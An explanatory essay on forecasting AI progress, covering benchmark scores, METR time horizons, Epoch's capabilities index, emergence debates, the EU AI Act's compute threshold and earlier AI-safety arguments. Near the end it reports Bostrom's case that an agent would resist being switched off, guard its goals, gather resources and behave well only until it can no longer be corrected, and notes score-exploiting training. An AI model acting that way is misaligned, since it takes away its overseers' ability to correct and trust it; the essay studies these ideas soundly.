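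Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, four months after launch. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. That harness treats every company's models alike, so its score is the right one to compare with earlier scores. The model scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working text. The 37-point difference is the effect of the software, not progress over time, because the foundation published both scores for the same model on the same day. With the second harness, the model gained nearly all the points it had missed with the first.

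Near-zero scores at launch are partly a result of how these benchmarks are made. Chollet and his colleagues kept only tasks that people found easy and current AI did poorly on. A low first score therefore confirms that they succeeded, but forecasters can infer little from it about how long the tasks will stay hard for AI. Once a benchmark is well known, companies have a strong incentive to work on it, so scores may rise faster than AI's general ability to handle new situations.

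### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and their colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which looked for the point where reasoning models break down. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten.

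Ordinary LLMs did at least as well as reasoning models on easy puzzles, but worse on moderately hard ones. Both kinds failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less working, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the correct method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The finding covered one technique, reasoning models as developers built them in early 2025, working without tools, but many people treated it as evidence about what LLMs could ever do.

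Alex Lawsen, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He wrote it partly as a joke and listed Anthropic's Claude as a co-author, but he raised two serious objections. One was that the models had to write out every move, so the longest solutions would not fit within their output limits. The other was that the Apple researchers had counted models as failing river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, namely those with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three.

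The objection about length explains only some of the results. Solving fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves, or more than 300,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, but the limit was 64,000. Ten disks take only about 10,000 tokens, however, and the models were already failing at that size. Lawsen also found that models could write a correct program for printing the solution to fifteen disks. The program is in many textbooks, which makes it easier to write, and writing it does not test whether a model can follow the method itself.

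The sudden collapse can also arise without a sudden change in ability. If a model makes each move correctly 99.5% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes the 127 moves for seven disks in 53% of attempts (0.995¹²⁷) and the 1,023 moves for ten disks in 0.6% (0.995¹⁰²³). This is the same formula LeCun used for compounding errors. But it cannot explain why the models wrote out less reasoning on harder puzzles, which looks more like abandoning the attempt.

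Later work confirmed only some of the findings. In July 2025 *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, by a group of researchers in Spain, repeated two of the experiments. Reasoning models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could solve it in stages. But when the researchers removed the impossible river crossings, the models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. In November *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by researchers at the technology company Cognizant, reported a solution to the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers asked an LLM for one move at a time, sampled several answers, and chose the move by vote. They also told it which strategy to follow, so they did not test whether it could find a long plan itself. Software had removed the limit on length within five months, but the observation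 that a reasoning model working alone eventually makes mistakes was still correct.

### Limitations that have lasted

At least three limitations that critics described years ago remained in 2026: uneven reliability, the lack of continual learning, and slow learning of physical skills.

The critics' best dated forecasts are about reliability. On 25 December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, Marcus made seven predictions about it. He expected it to make foolish errors that were hard to foresee, to hallucinate often, and to be too unreliable for medical advice. The predictions about errors and hallucination were clearly correct. Marcus (2025) says in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* that almost all seven remained true of every later model. This is his own assessment, and at least one prediction needs qualifying. He had expected that people would not be able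 to connect GPT-4's output reliably to other programs. Every agent now works by connecting a model's output to other programs, although agents still make mistakes.

Nobody disputes some of the claims that are correct. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access to it. Alexander declined the bet in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* because he also expected them to find many failures.

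Chatbots still fail questions that a child could answer. IBM describes two that people have shared online. One asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, and the other involves an upside-down cup. Like Marcus's GPT-2 prompts, these became known because models failed them, so they do not show how often models fail. In 2026, Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own everyday work, and none met its standard for an employee. This is better evidence because Epoch had not chosen the tasks to make the models fail.

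LLMs as companies normally use them in 2026 still lack continual learning, but results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this matters less than it seemed to. With good software for managing its working text, GPT-6 Astra learned to play unfamiliar games almost as efficiently as skilled people. Each game is short, though, so success does not show that notes can replace months of experience or the kind of study in Byrnes's linear algebra experiment.

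LeCun's claims about physical skill have held up much better than his example of the table. In March 2024, according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he compared AI systems with teenagers learning to drive, and also said that a 10-year-old can learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in one go, while AI systems cannot. The driving claim is about how quickly a system learns, and Waymo's cars do not refute it, because they needed vastly more practice than a teenager. Still, a company can often build a useful product without matching how quickly people learn.

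### Why the record gives no success rate

People repeat lists of failed claims about AI because they are entertaining, but few repeat a correct prediction, such as that GPT-4 would hallucinate. In Vox's *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong*, a reporter describes bookmarking confident claims that LLMs cannot do some reasoning task. She finds that a leading model can already do it reasonably often. Her bookmarks are more reliable than memory, but she gives no count and saves only the claims that catch her attention.

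A list of past claims that AI would not do something can make sceptics look wrong more often than they were, if people retell wrong claims more often than correct ones. For example, say 30 of 100 claims that AI will not do something by a certain date turn out wrong. If people retell half of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones, the list will contain 15 wrong claims and three or four correct ones. A reader would conclude that sceptics are wrong about 80% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. Some lists also include statements that were not forecasts, such as Ng's 2016 table of what AI could already do.

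Claims without dates create a further bias. A claim that AI will *never* do something can be proved wrong at any time but can't be proved right, so the share of such claims that have failed can only rise, even if most of them still stand.

The bets avoid these problems but are far too few. Only the one between Alexander and Vitor is settled. If Caplan loses too, sceptics will have lost both, but that result would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with sceptics' claims failing only 22% of the time. The other cases in this record are famous, so counting them would repeat the selection problem. The record does not support any particular success rate for claims about what AI cannot do.

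Claims that AI could not handle a specific question, picture, exam or puzzle did worst, and several failed within three years. Anyone can check the answer, and developers can keep adding training or software until a system gets it right. Claims about a narrowly defined technique lasted longer, often because developers changed the technique instead of overcoming its limits. Claims about general reliability and about how systems learn have lasted longest. But claims about reliability are easier to defend, because critics can point to any new mistake, while developers would have to show that mistakes had become rare across everything people use AI for.

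## Whether measured progress holds its course when techniques change

AI has gone from failing an exam or puzzle to passing it within a year or two. Trends combine many tasks and systems, so they may change less abruptly. A new technique could make a trend jump, after which progress continues at the old rate from a higher level. It could change the slope, making progress faster or slower from then on. Or it could leave the line unchanged by supplying the same yearly improvement as the old technique did. A forecast that extends the old line will be off by a fixed amount after a jump, by a growing amount after a change of slope, and not at all if the line stays the same.

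### Jumps in the history of technology

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in past technologies to learn how likely one is in AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measures the size of a jump, or discontinuity, in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its example, a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly did not belong to it.

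The researchers examined 38 trends, from the span of bridges to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty of them had at least one jump that put progress ten or more years ahead of the trend. The researchers found 88 such jumps, 39 of them large, but only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. The atomic bomb, one of the ten, put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend. The researchers had picked trends they expected to contain jumps, so their counts are a loose upper bound on how common jumps are elsewhere. Even in these trends, large robust jumps accounted for only about 14% of total progress on average.

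Some famous inventions barely show up in measured trends. Penicillin caused no sudden change in American deaths from syphilis. The deep network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 was at most a few years ahead of the trend, which was only two years long. Chess programs' ratings rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. ImageNet and chess were the only two AI trends in the study, which is too few to show that AI progress is unusually smooth.

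Changes of slope were common too. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once. In 14 of them, a change coincided with a jump. In 1956, for example, the Fairey Delta 2 put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of its trend, and the record then rose by 129 miles per hour a year instead of 16. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect progress to continue faster than before the jump.

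Grace uses the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, to explain how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could fly far enough to compete for the fastest crossing. When one could, its average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner, so sixteen years of improvement showed up in the record at once. Someone who had plotted the speed and range of aeroplanes, as well as the speed of ships, could have seen this coming. A graph of AI records might similarly miss a technique that is improving quickly but has not yet caught up with the leading systems.

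The size of a jump also depends on the growth curve the researchers assumed. They found eleven moderate jumps in the tonnage of Royal Navy ships when they assumed linear or exponential growth, but none when they assumed hyperbolic growth, which accelerates towards a date when it becomes infinite.

### Doubling times in METR's series

METR's time horizons show a change of slope, but the size of the change depends heavily on the starting date. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the following doubling times for the 50% horizon of the leading models. The last column converts them into growth per year.

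| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

Suppose the leading model today has a horizon of five hours. At the first rate, the leading model two years from now will have a horizon of about 65 hours, or less than two working weeks. At the last rate, its horizon will be about 1,500 hours, or nine months of full-time work. Both forecasts extend a measured trend, so the rule "extend the trend" doesn't determine which to use.

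The measured rate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR had just enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old set and 131 on the new one. The new tasks lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but METR had reused its old estimates for the earliest models instead of rerunning them.

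Long tasks are the weakest part of the series. Of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. It estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. METR has since said that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that agents do substantially worse when scoring covers the whole result rather than only what an automatic test can check. The evidence that horizons began to grow faster is quite good, but the current rate is very uncertain.

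A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable part of companies' spending on computation. The reasoning is plausible. A company can increase its spending on reinforcement learning tenfold at little extra cost while it is a small part of the budget, but once it is half the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does. Unlike the three doubling times, this forecast gives a cause that people can check.

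### Epoch's capabilities index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Like METR's method, it is related to the statistics behind school examinations, which estimate the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together. In a simple version, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly is

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

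where *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones, so the index has no fixed maximum. The price is that its points have no everyday meaning. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures everything else on that scale.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. Epoch fitted the records with a line that could bend once, and the line fit best with the bend at 8 April 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. When Epoch repeated the analysis on resampled data, the 90% intervals were 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

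That interval ends before OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, which is evidence against crediting them with the speed-up. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also puts the start of the faster trend in METR's series before that release, at around February or March 2024. One commenter suggested that Anthropic might already have used reinforcement learning to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out that June and was unusually good at programming.

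The early date may also result from the method, because Epoch AI required the two parts of its line to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, such a line can fit the jump only if the steep part starts early. In September 2024, the reasoning model o1-mini scored about four points higher on the index than Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best non-reasoning model of that month. Epoch AI has since found that the record for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. At that difference of eight points a year, a four-point gap takes half a year to build up, so the bend would appear in about March 2024 even if nothing had changed until September. This rough calculation shows that a bend in April is compatible with reasoning models as the main cause.

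Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more directly by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checking how well they predicted the rest. On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. Some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine an exact rate.

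The three measures, which lean towards programming and mathematics, were the index itself, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions for which companies had not trained their models. A single straight line fitted its scores best, but Epoch had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. A new technique can change the trend in the areas where developers apply it and leave other trends much the same.

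The jump was tiny by AI Impacts' standard. At six points a year, four points is eight months of progress. A ten-year jump would have required 60 points in a single step, and only 36 points separate GPT-4 from Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026. Ten years is a very long time in AI, so a forecaster may well care about jumps too small to count in the historical study.

GPT-4 shows how a single strong system can make progress appear to have stopped. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* calls it a real outlier at launch, and reports that the typical record holder since early 2024 has kept the lead for about seven weeks. In Epoch's data, the record rose by less than one point in the eleven months after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. Someone looking at this data in February 2024 could reasonably have concluded that LLMs had stopped improving, about two months before what Epoch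 estimates was the start of the faster trend.

### A sigmoid with its midpoint in 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, challenged the idea that METR's series rules out a slowdown. METR had considered a sigmoid and reported that its midpoint, or inflection, would lie far in the future. The three researchers fitted their own sigmoid to the 15 leading models in METR's data, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and estimated the inflection at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

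A sigmoid of this kind is at half its ceiling at the inflection. METR estimated 94 minutes for o3, released shortly before the inflection, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released shortly after. The fitted ceiling must therefore have been around 200 minutes.

The result depends on how Ge and colleagues measured error. They minimised the squared error in minutes, so a ten-minute miss counts the same for GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, as for GPT-5, whose horizon was over two hours. The most recent models therefore determine nearly the whole curve. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a doubling in 2020 the same weight as a doubling in 2025. Measured in Ge and colleagues' way, the error was 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this comparison is unfair, because METR had not fitted its curve to minimise that error and the sigmoid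 has an extra parameter.

Another row of their results shows how unfair the comparison is. They also fitted a more flexible exponential model, which can reproduce METR's simple exponential almost exactly. It should be able to score at least as well, but it scored worse, at 2,875. The scores mostly reflect what each fitting procedure minimised, so they are poor evidence about the shape of progress.

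The simple sigmoid has failed as a forecast, because later models exceeded its ceiling. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the data, and METR estimated its time horizon at 289 minutes on the same set of tasks. The 95% interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone could not distinguish a plateau from continued exponential growth. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours, and METR later lowered that estimate to about 12 hours. It then estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but the change had raised GPT-5's horizon by only 55%, which is too little to explain an estimate of 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling.

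### Multiplying base ability by reasoning ability

Ge and colleagues regarded that sigmoid mainly as a warning, and their second model is more interesting. It divides an LLM's ability into what it can do without reasoning training and what reasoning adds:

*h* = γ₁ × base(*d*) × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning(*d*)).

Here *h* is the time horizon, *d* is the model's release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Each part follows its own sigmoid over time, and the reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning training. The two parts multiply because reasoning is of little use to a weak model but makes a strong one much better. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026.

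This model's projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. After June 2026 each part can at most double, so the horizon stays below four times its level then. But both projections were already too low by early July, because growth had sped up and neither allowed for that. Doubling GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173-minute horizon every seven months gives about six and a half hours in early July, and METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 had passed that in February.

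The predicted flattening is harder to check because METR has too few tasks long enough to measure it. Epoch's index does not yet show a slowdown. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, four or five points above the June record. But three months is too short to rule out a slowdown, and the index need not flatten when the horizon does.

Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about what happens when several techniques reach their limits one after another. They multiplied *k* sigmoids with the same shape and evenly spaced inflections:

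*f*(*x*) = σ(*x* − α) × σ(*x* − 2α) × … × σ(*x* − *k*α),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), *x* is time and α, the gap between inflections, is at least 2. Before the first inflection, *f* grows almost exactly like e^(*kx*). Between the first and the last, it keeps growing roughly exponentially, but at a falling rate. After the last it is always between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling, so it can grow at most fourfold more.

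An example with three techniques shows why. While all three are improving, each multiplies the total by about e per unit of time, so together they multiply it by e³, or about 20. When the first flattens, the factor falls to e², or about 7. It falls to e, or about 2.7, when the second flattens, and growth stops when the third does.

The theorem does not fit METR's series as neatly as Ge and colleagues suggest. It assumes that all the techniques are improving from the start, so growth can only slow down as they reach their limits. But METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024. S-curves can produce that speedup only if a new, steeper one joins partway through, as reasoning does in Ge and colleagues' regression. Kurzweil's account of computing also relied on new S-curves replacing old ones.

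The failed fit does not refute Ge and colleagues' point that long-run exponential growth needs a supply of new techniques if the gains from each one eventually flatten. They leave specialists to judge how likely another advance as large as reasoning is, and their data are too early to show how much further reasoning models will improve. A forecaster can therefore accept that growth depends on new techniques without accepting that it was due to end in 2026.

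### Why equal multiples are not equal steps

A straight line on METR's graph means the horizon keeps multiplying by the same factor. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress.

METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at Berkeley, replaced the straight line with a flexible curve *g* that can rise but not fall:

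ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *A* − *B* × *g*(log₂ *t*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the human time, *A* the ability of the AI system and *B* a constant shared by all of them. The fitted curve was close to straight over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A system that can do two-minute tasks can therefore do many thirty-minute ones with little extra ability. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

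This mostly affects systems from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons fell within the flat stretch. For some of them, the new estimates are outside METR's 95% intervals. Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on task families they had left out of the fitting. The curves predicted success better than METR's straight line on all twelve measures, though the margins were small for most individual systems.

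The speed-up since 2024 is probably not an artifact of the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability *A* without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, it followed METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's straight-line assumption had averaged over the flat stretch, so its graph tracks ability quite well even where the minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's data.

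Their warning matters more for the future. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and nobody knows how steeply difficulty rises for longer ones. If month-long tasks are hardly more difficult than week-long ones, a modest improvement in AI systems could move the horizon from a week to a month. If difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could appear to stall while systems were still getting better. In either case, the trend on the graph would change without any new technique.

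### Jumps that come from the metric

The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, is one of the largest discontinuities AI Impacts found. It was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for sending a 140-character message. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, and according to Grace, a ship would have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Whether the cable counts as a jump in progress therefore depends on the length of message used to measure it.

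A similar dispute arose over LLMs. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For instance, versions of GPT-3 with up to several billion parameters got almost no three-digit additions right, but accuracy rose sharply at about 13 billion. If abilities often appear this way, a smooth trend does little to rule out surprises, even while the technique stays the same.

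Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the metric often creates the jump. Suppose that a correct answer has ten parts, that a model gets each part right with probability *p*, and that the test gives credit only if all ten are right. The score is then *p*¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each part right | Score on the whole answer |
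|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A large improvement on each part, from 50% to 80%, leaves the score near the bottom of the scale, but a further improvement to 99% takes it almost to the top. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in the test collection BIG-bench appeared under two metrics, one that gave credit only for an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model rated the right option highest. When they instead measured how far GPT-3's sums were from the right answer, accuracy improved smoothly with model size. They also produced apparent emergence in image networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

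Wei and colleagues had noticed part of this themselves. On some tasks, the probability that models gave to the right answer rose well before their scores did. The disagreement is partly about which measure matters. A customer who needs a correct invoice gets no benefit from a program that fills in only eight of the ten fields correctly, so the jump in the all-or-nothing score is real for that customer. To predict that jump, a forecaster should track the success rate on each part of the task.

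Later work found that the choice of metric does not explain every jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their average error in predicting text instead of by their size. On several tests, including school mathematics, models did no better than guessing until that error fell below a threshold, even when the researchers used smoother metrics. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found a way to forecast some jumps. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the jump appear at a smaller size, and used that shift to predict when models without the extra training would improve. The method worked for models trained with up to about four times as much computation as the small ones.

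These methods predict what happens when developers make the same kind of model larger, but cannot easily predict the effect of a different kind of training. LLMs scored near the bottom of the first ARC-AGI benchmark even as they grew larger, until reasoning training raised the score. Forecasters could not have predicted that OpenAI was about to train o3 by applying a smoother metric to the earlier models.

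## How much earlier analysis survives a change of technique

Some people conclude from cases like o3 that each revolution in AI makes earlier analysis obsolete. If they are right, there is little point in studying today's systems to prepare for later ones. Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar claim, that the history of science gives reason to expect the best current theories to fail.

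### Laudan's list and Worrall's reply

The claim is known as the pessimistic induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, the argument is that because scientists have abandoned many theories, we should expect current theories to be abandoned too, and so should not believe them.

Much of the evidence comes from the philosopher Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), which lists a dozen once-successful theories whose central objects, as far as anyone can now tell, do not exist. One was Augustin Fresnel's theory that light is a vibration in an invisible substance called the ether. It implied that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot in the middle, and experimenters found the spot.

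Laudan guessed that for every successful theory whose central objects scientists still believe in, there were half a dozen whose central objects they no longer believe in. Taken literally, that gives a successful theory a one in seven chance of lasting. But he did not count the theories, and famous failures are easy to remember. He also wanted to show only that a theory's success is poor evidence of its truth, which is a narrower claim than the pessimistic induction. For example, geologists between 1920 and 1960 explained a good deal about the earth's crust while believing that continents do not move sideways.

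John Worrall replied in 1989 that the structure of a theory often survives even if its objects do not. Fresnel had worked out how much light a surface reflects. For light polarised at right angles to the plane in which it travels, the reflected share is

sin²(*i* − *r*) / sin²(*i* + *r*),

where *i* is the angle at which the light arrives and *r* the angle at which it continues inside the material. For light striking ordinary glass at 45 degrees, this gives about 9%. James Clerk Maxwell later explained light as a wave in the electromagnetic field, and physicists eventually gave up the ether, but they kept Fresnel's formula and still get 9%.

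In *Structural Realism*, Votsis traces this idea to the mathematician Henri Poincaré and describes its supporters as holding that structure survives because it is at least approximately true. Laudan had already objected to some versions of it, writing that new theories often drop the laws and mechanisms of old ones, and sometimes even their correct predictions. He also thought that keeping only the equations would satisfy nobody but "closet positivists", since people who believe a theory also believe in its objects. A forecaster can settle for less, because a relation that keeps giving the right answer is useful even if everyone was wrong about what explains it.

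It is harder to tell which part of a theory is structure before the next theory replaces it. Maxwell considered the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical object in physics, but later physicists dropped the ether and kept his equations.

In AI, the nearest thing to structure is probably a relation between how developers train or use a system and how it then behaves, if people can state the relation without naming a technique. "Training that rewards a score will produce systems that exploit flaws in the score" is one example. "Programmers will write an AI's goals in code" instead describes one way of building AI, much as the ether was one account of what light travels through. The economic forecasts that Erdil criticised contained many statements of the second kind. The analysis that people in law and AI safety wrote before ChatGPT contains both kinds.

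### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and imposed strict duties on high-risk ones, such as screening job applications. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 the year before.

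The drafters had tried to prepare for changes of technique. An annex defined AI by a list of techniques, from hand-written rules to deep learning, and the Commission could add to it. The list already covered LLMs, as a form of deep learning. The trouble came from the assumption that every system has an intended purpose its provider can state. The same LLM can screen job applications, tutor a child and write software, and its developer may have intended none of these uses.

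Lawmakers were aware of this problem before ChatGPT. EU governments had begun discussing general-purpose systems in November 2021, though their first draft largely exempted them. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament proposed duties for the developers of the underlying models, and in December 2023 negotiators agreed on separate rules for those models.

The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk". A company has to test such a model for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At the end of 2023, the Commission thought this threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

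A common estimate of the computation needed to train an LLM is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 140 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens comes out just above the threshold. In 2023 this was a reasonable way to pick out the most capable models, because developers were improving LLMs mainly by making both numbers larger.

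The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, six weeks before OpenAI released o1. Reasoning models such as o1 gain part of their ability from computation at the time of use, but the Act's threshold counts only training. Producing a token takes roughly 2*N* operations, so a 500-token answer from the 140-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of working, it takes about a hundred times as many, but the total counted under the Act stays the same. The extra computation that raised o3's score on the first ARC-AGI benchmark also took place at the time of use.

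A strong reasoning model can also stay below the threshold. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built it from a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for that training, a third of the threshold, and outside estimates suggest that the reasoning training added much less than that.

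The law lets the Commission change the threshold or place a model below 10²⁵ in the stricter group because of what the model can do or how many people use it. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission acknowledged that training computation is an imperfect proxy for capability but kept using it. It also said that a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Adding reasoning to an existing model could improve it a great deal and use less computation than that. A code of practice from the same month, which outside experts drafted for the Commission, deals with the problem more directly. Companies that follow it are expected to vary the computation, tools and software available to a model when they test it for serious risks.

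The threshold still covers the largest companies' leading models, which use far more than 10²⁵ operations in training. But it has become worse at excluding models that aren't dangerous and at including small models that are. If better algorithms cut the computation needed to a third each year, as Epoch AI estimated, a level of ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026.

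The part of the 2021 proposal about uses has lasted best. An employer who screens applications with an LLM is doing the same high-risk task as one who used a statistical program in 2021, and the applicant has the same reasons to want protection. Agents may make even this part harder to apply, because someone who tells a general-purpose agent to fill a vacancy may get a system that screens applicants, although nobody designed or sold it for that.

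### Bostrom, Christiano and goal-seeking agents

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known statement of the older case for worrying about advanced AI. Bostrom argued that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal, so intelligence alone would not make it benevolent. He also argued that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to prove theorems are both more likely to succeed if they stay switched on, keep their present goals and acquire resources. He warned that such an agent might behave well while it was weak and stop behaving well once people could no longer correct it.

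These arguments are about agents that choose actions to reach goals, so they don't depend on neural networks or any other technique. But many of the illustrations assumed that programmers would have to specify the agent's goals. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine given the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins.

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for studying the techniques that already existed. He thought developers might build human-level AI by scaling them up, without any new insight into how intelligence works, and called this possibility "prosaic" AI. Researchers could experiment with known techniques but only speculate about unknown ones. If existing techniques were enough, powerful AI would also come sooner and leave less time to prepare.

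His own work supports the case quite well. In 2017 he and his colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, a move that is hard to define in code. About 900 times, people watched a pair of short clips and picked the better one. A network trained on their choices then scored the robot's attempts. Five years later OpenAI used the same basic method to turn an LLM into ChatGPT. The method carried over from simulated robots to transformers trained on text because it needed only a system that could learn from a score and people who could tell which of two outputs was better.

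### Barnett on GPT-4 and human values

ChatGPT and GPT-4 made much of the older discussion look dated because they answered questions and mostly did what people meant. In October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that this should change people's minds about how hard it is to specify human values.

*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) quotes Barnett's conclusion that identifying human values was easier than people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, had originally suggested. Barnett's evidence was that GPT-4 followed basic instructions reliably, could tell moral from immoral actions fairly well, and generally did what he intended rather than what he had literally asked. He did not claim that anyone had completely solved the problem.

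One of MIRI's examples was a robot told to fill a cauldron, as in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Suppose its programmers give it a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. Once the robot is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, its expected score is 0.999. If another bucket would make it 99.99% sure, pouring it in raises the expected score by 0.0009. The programmers forgot to subtract anything for a flooded workshop, so the robot keeps pouring, though GPT-4 could easily have explained why it should stop.

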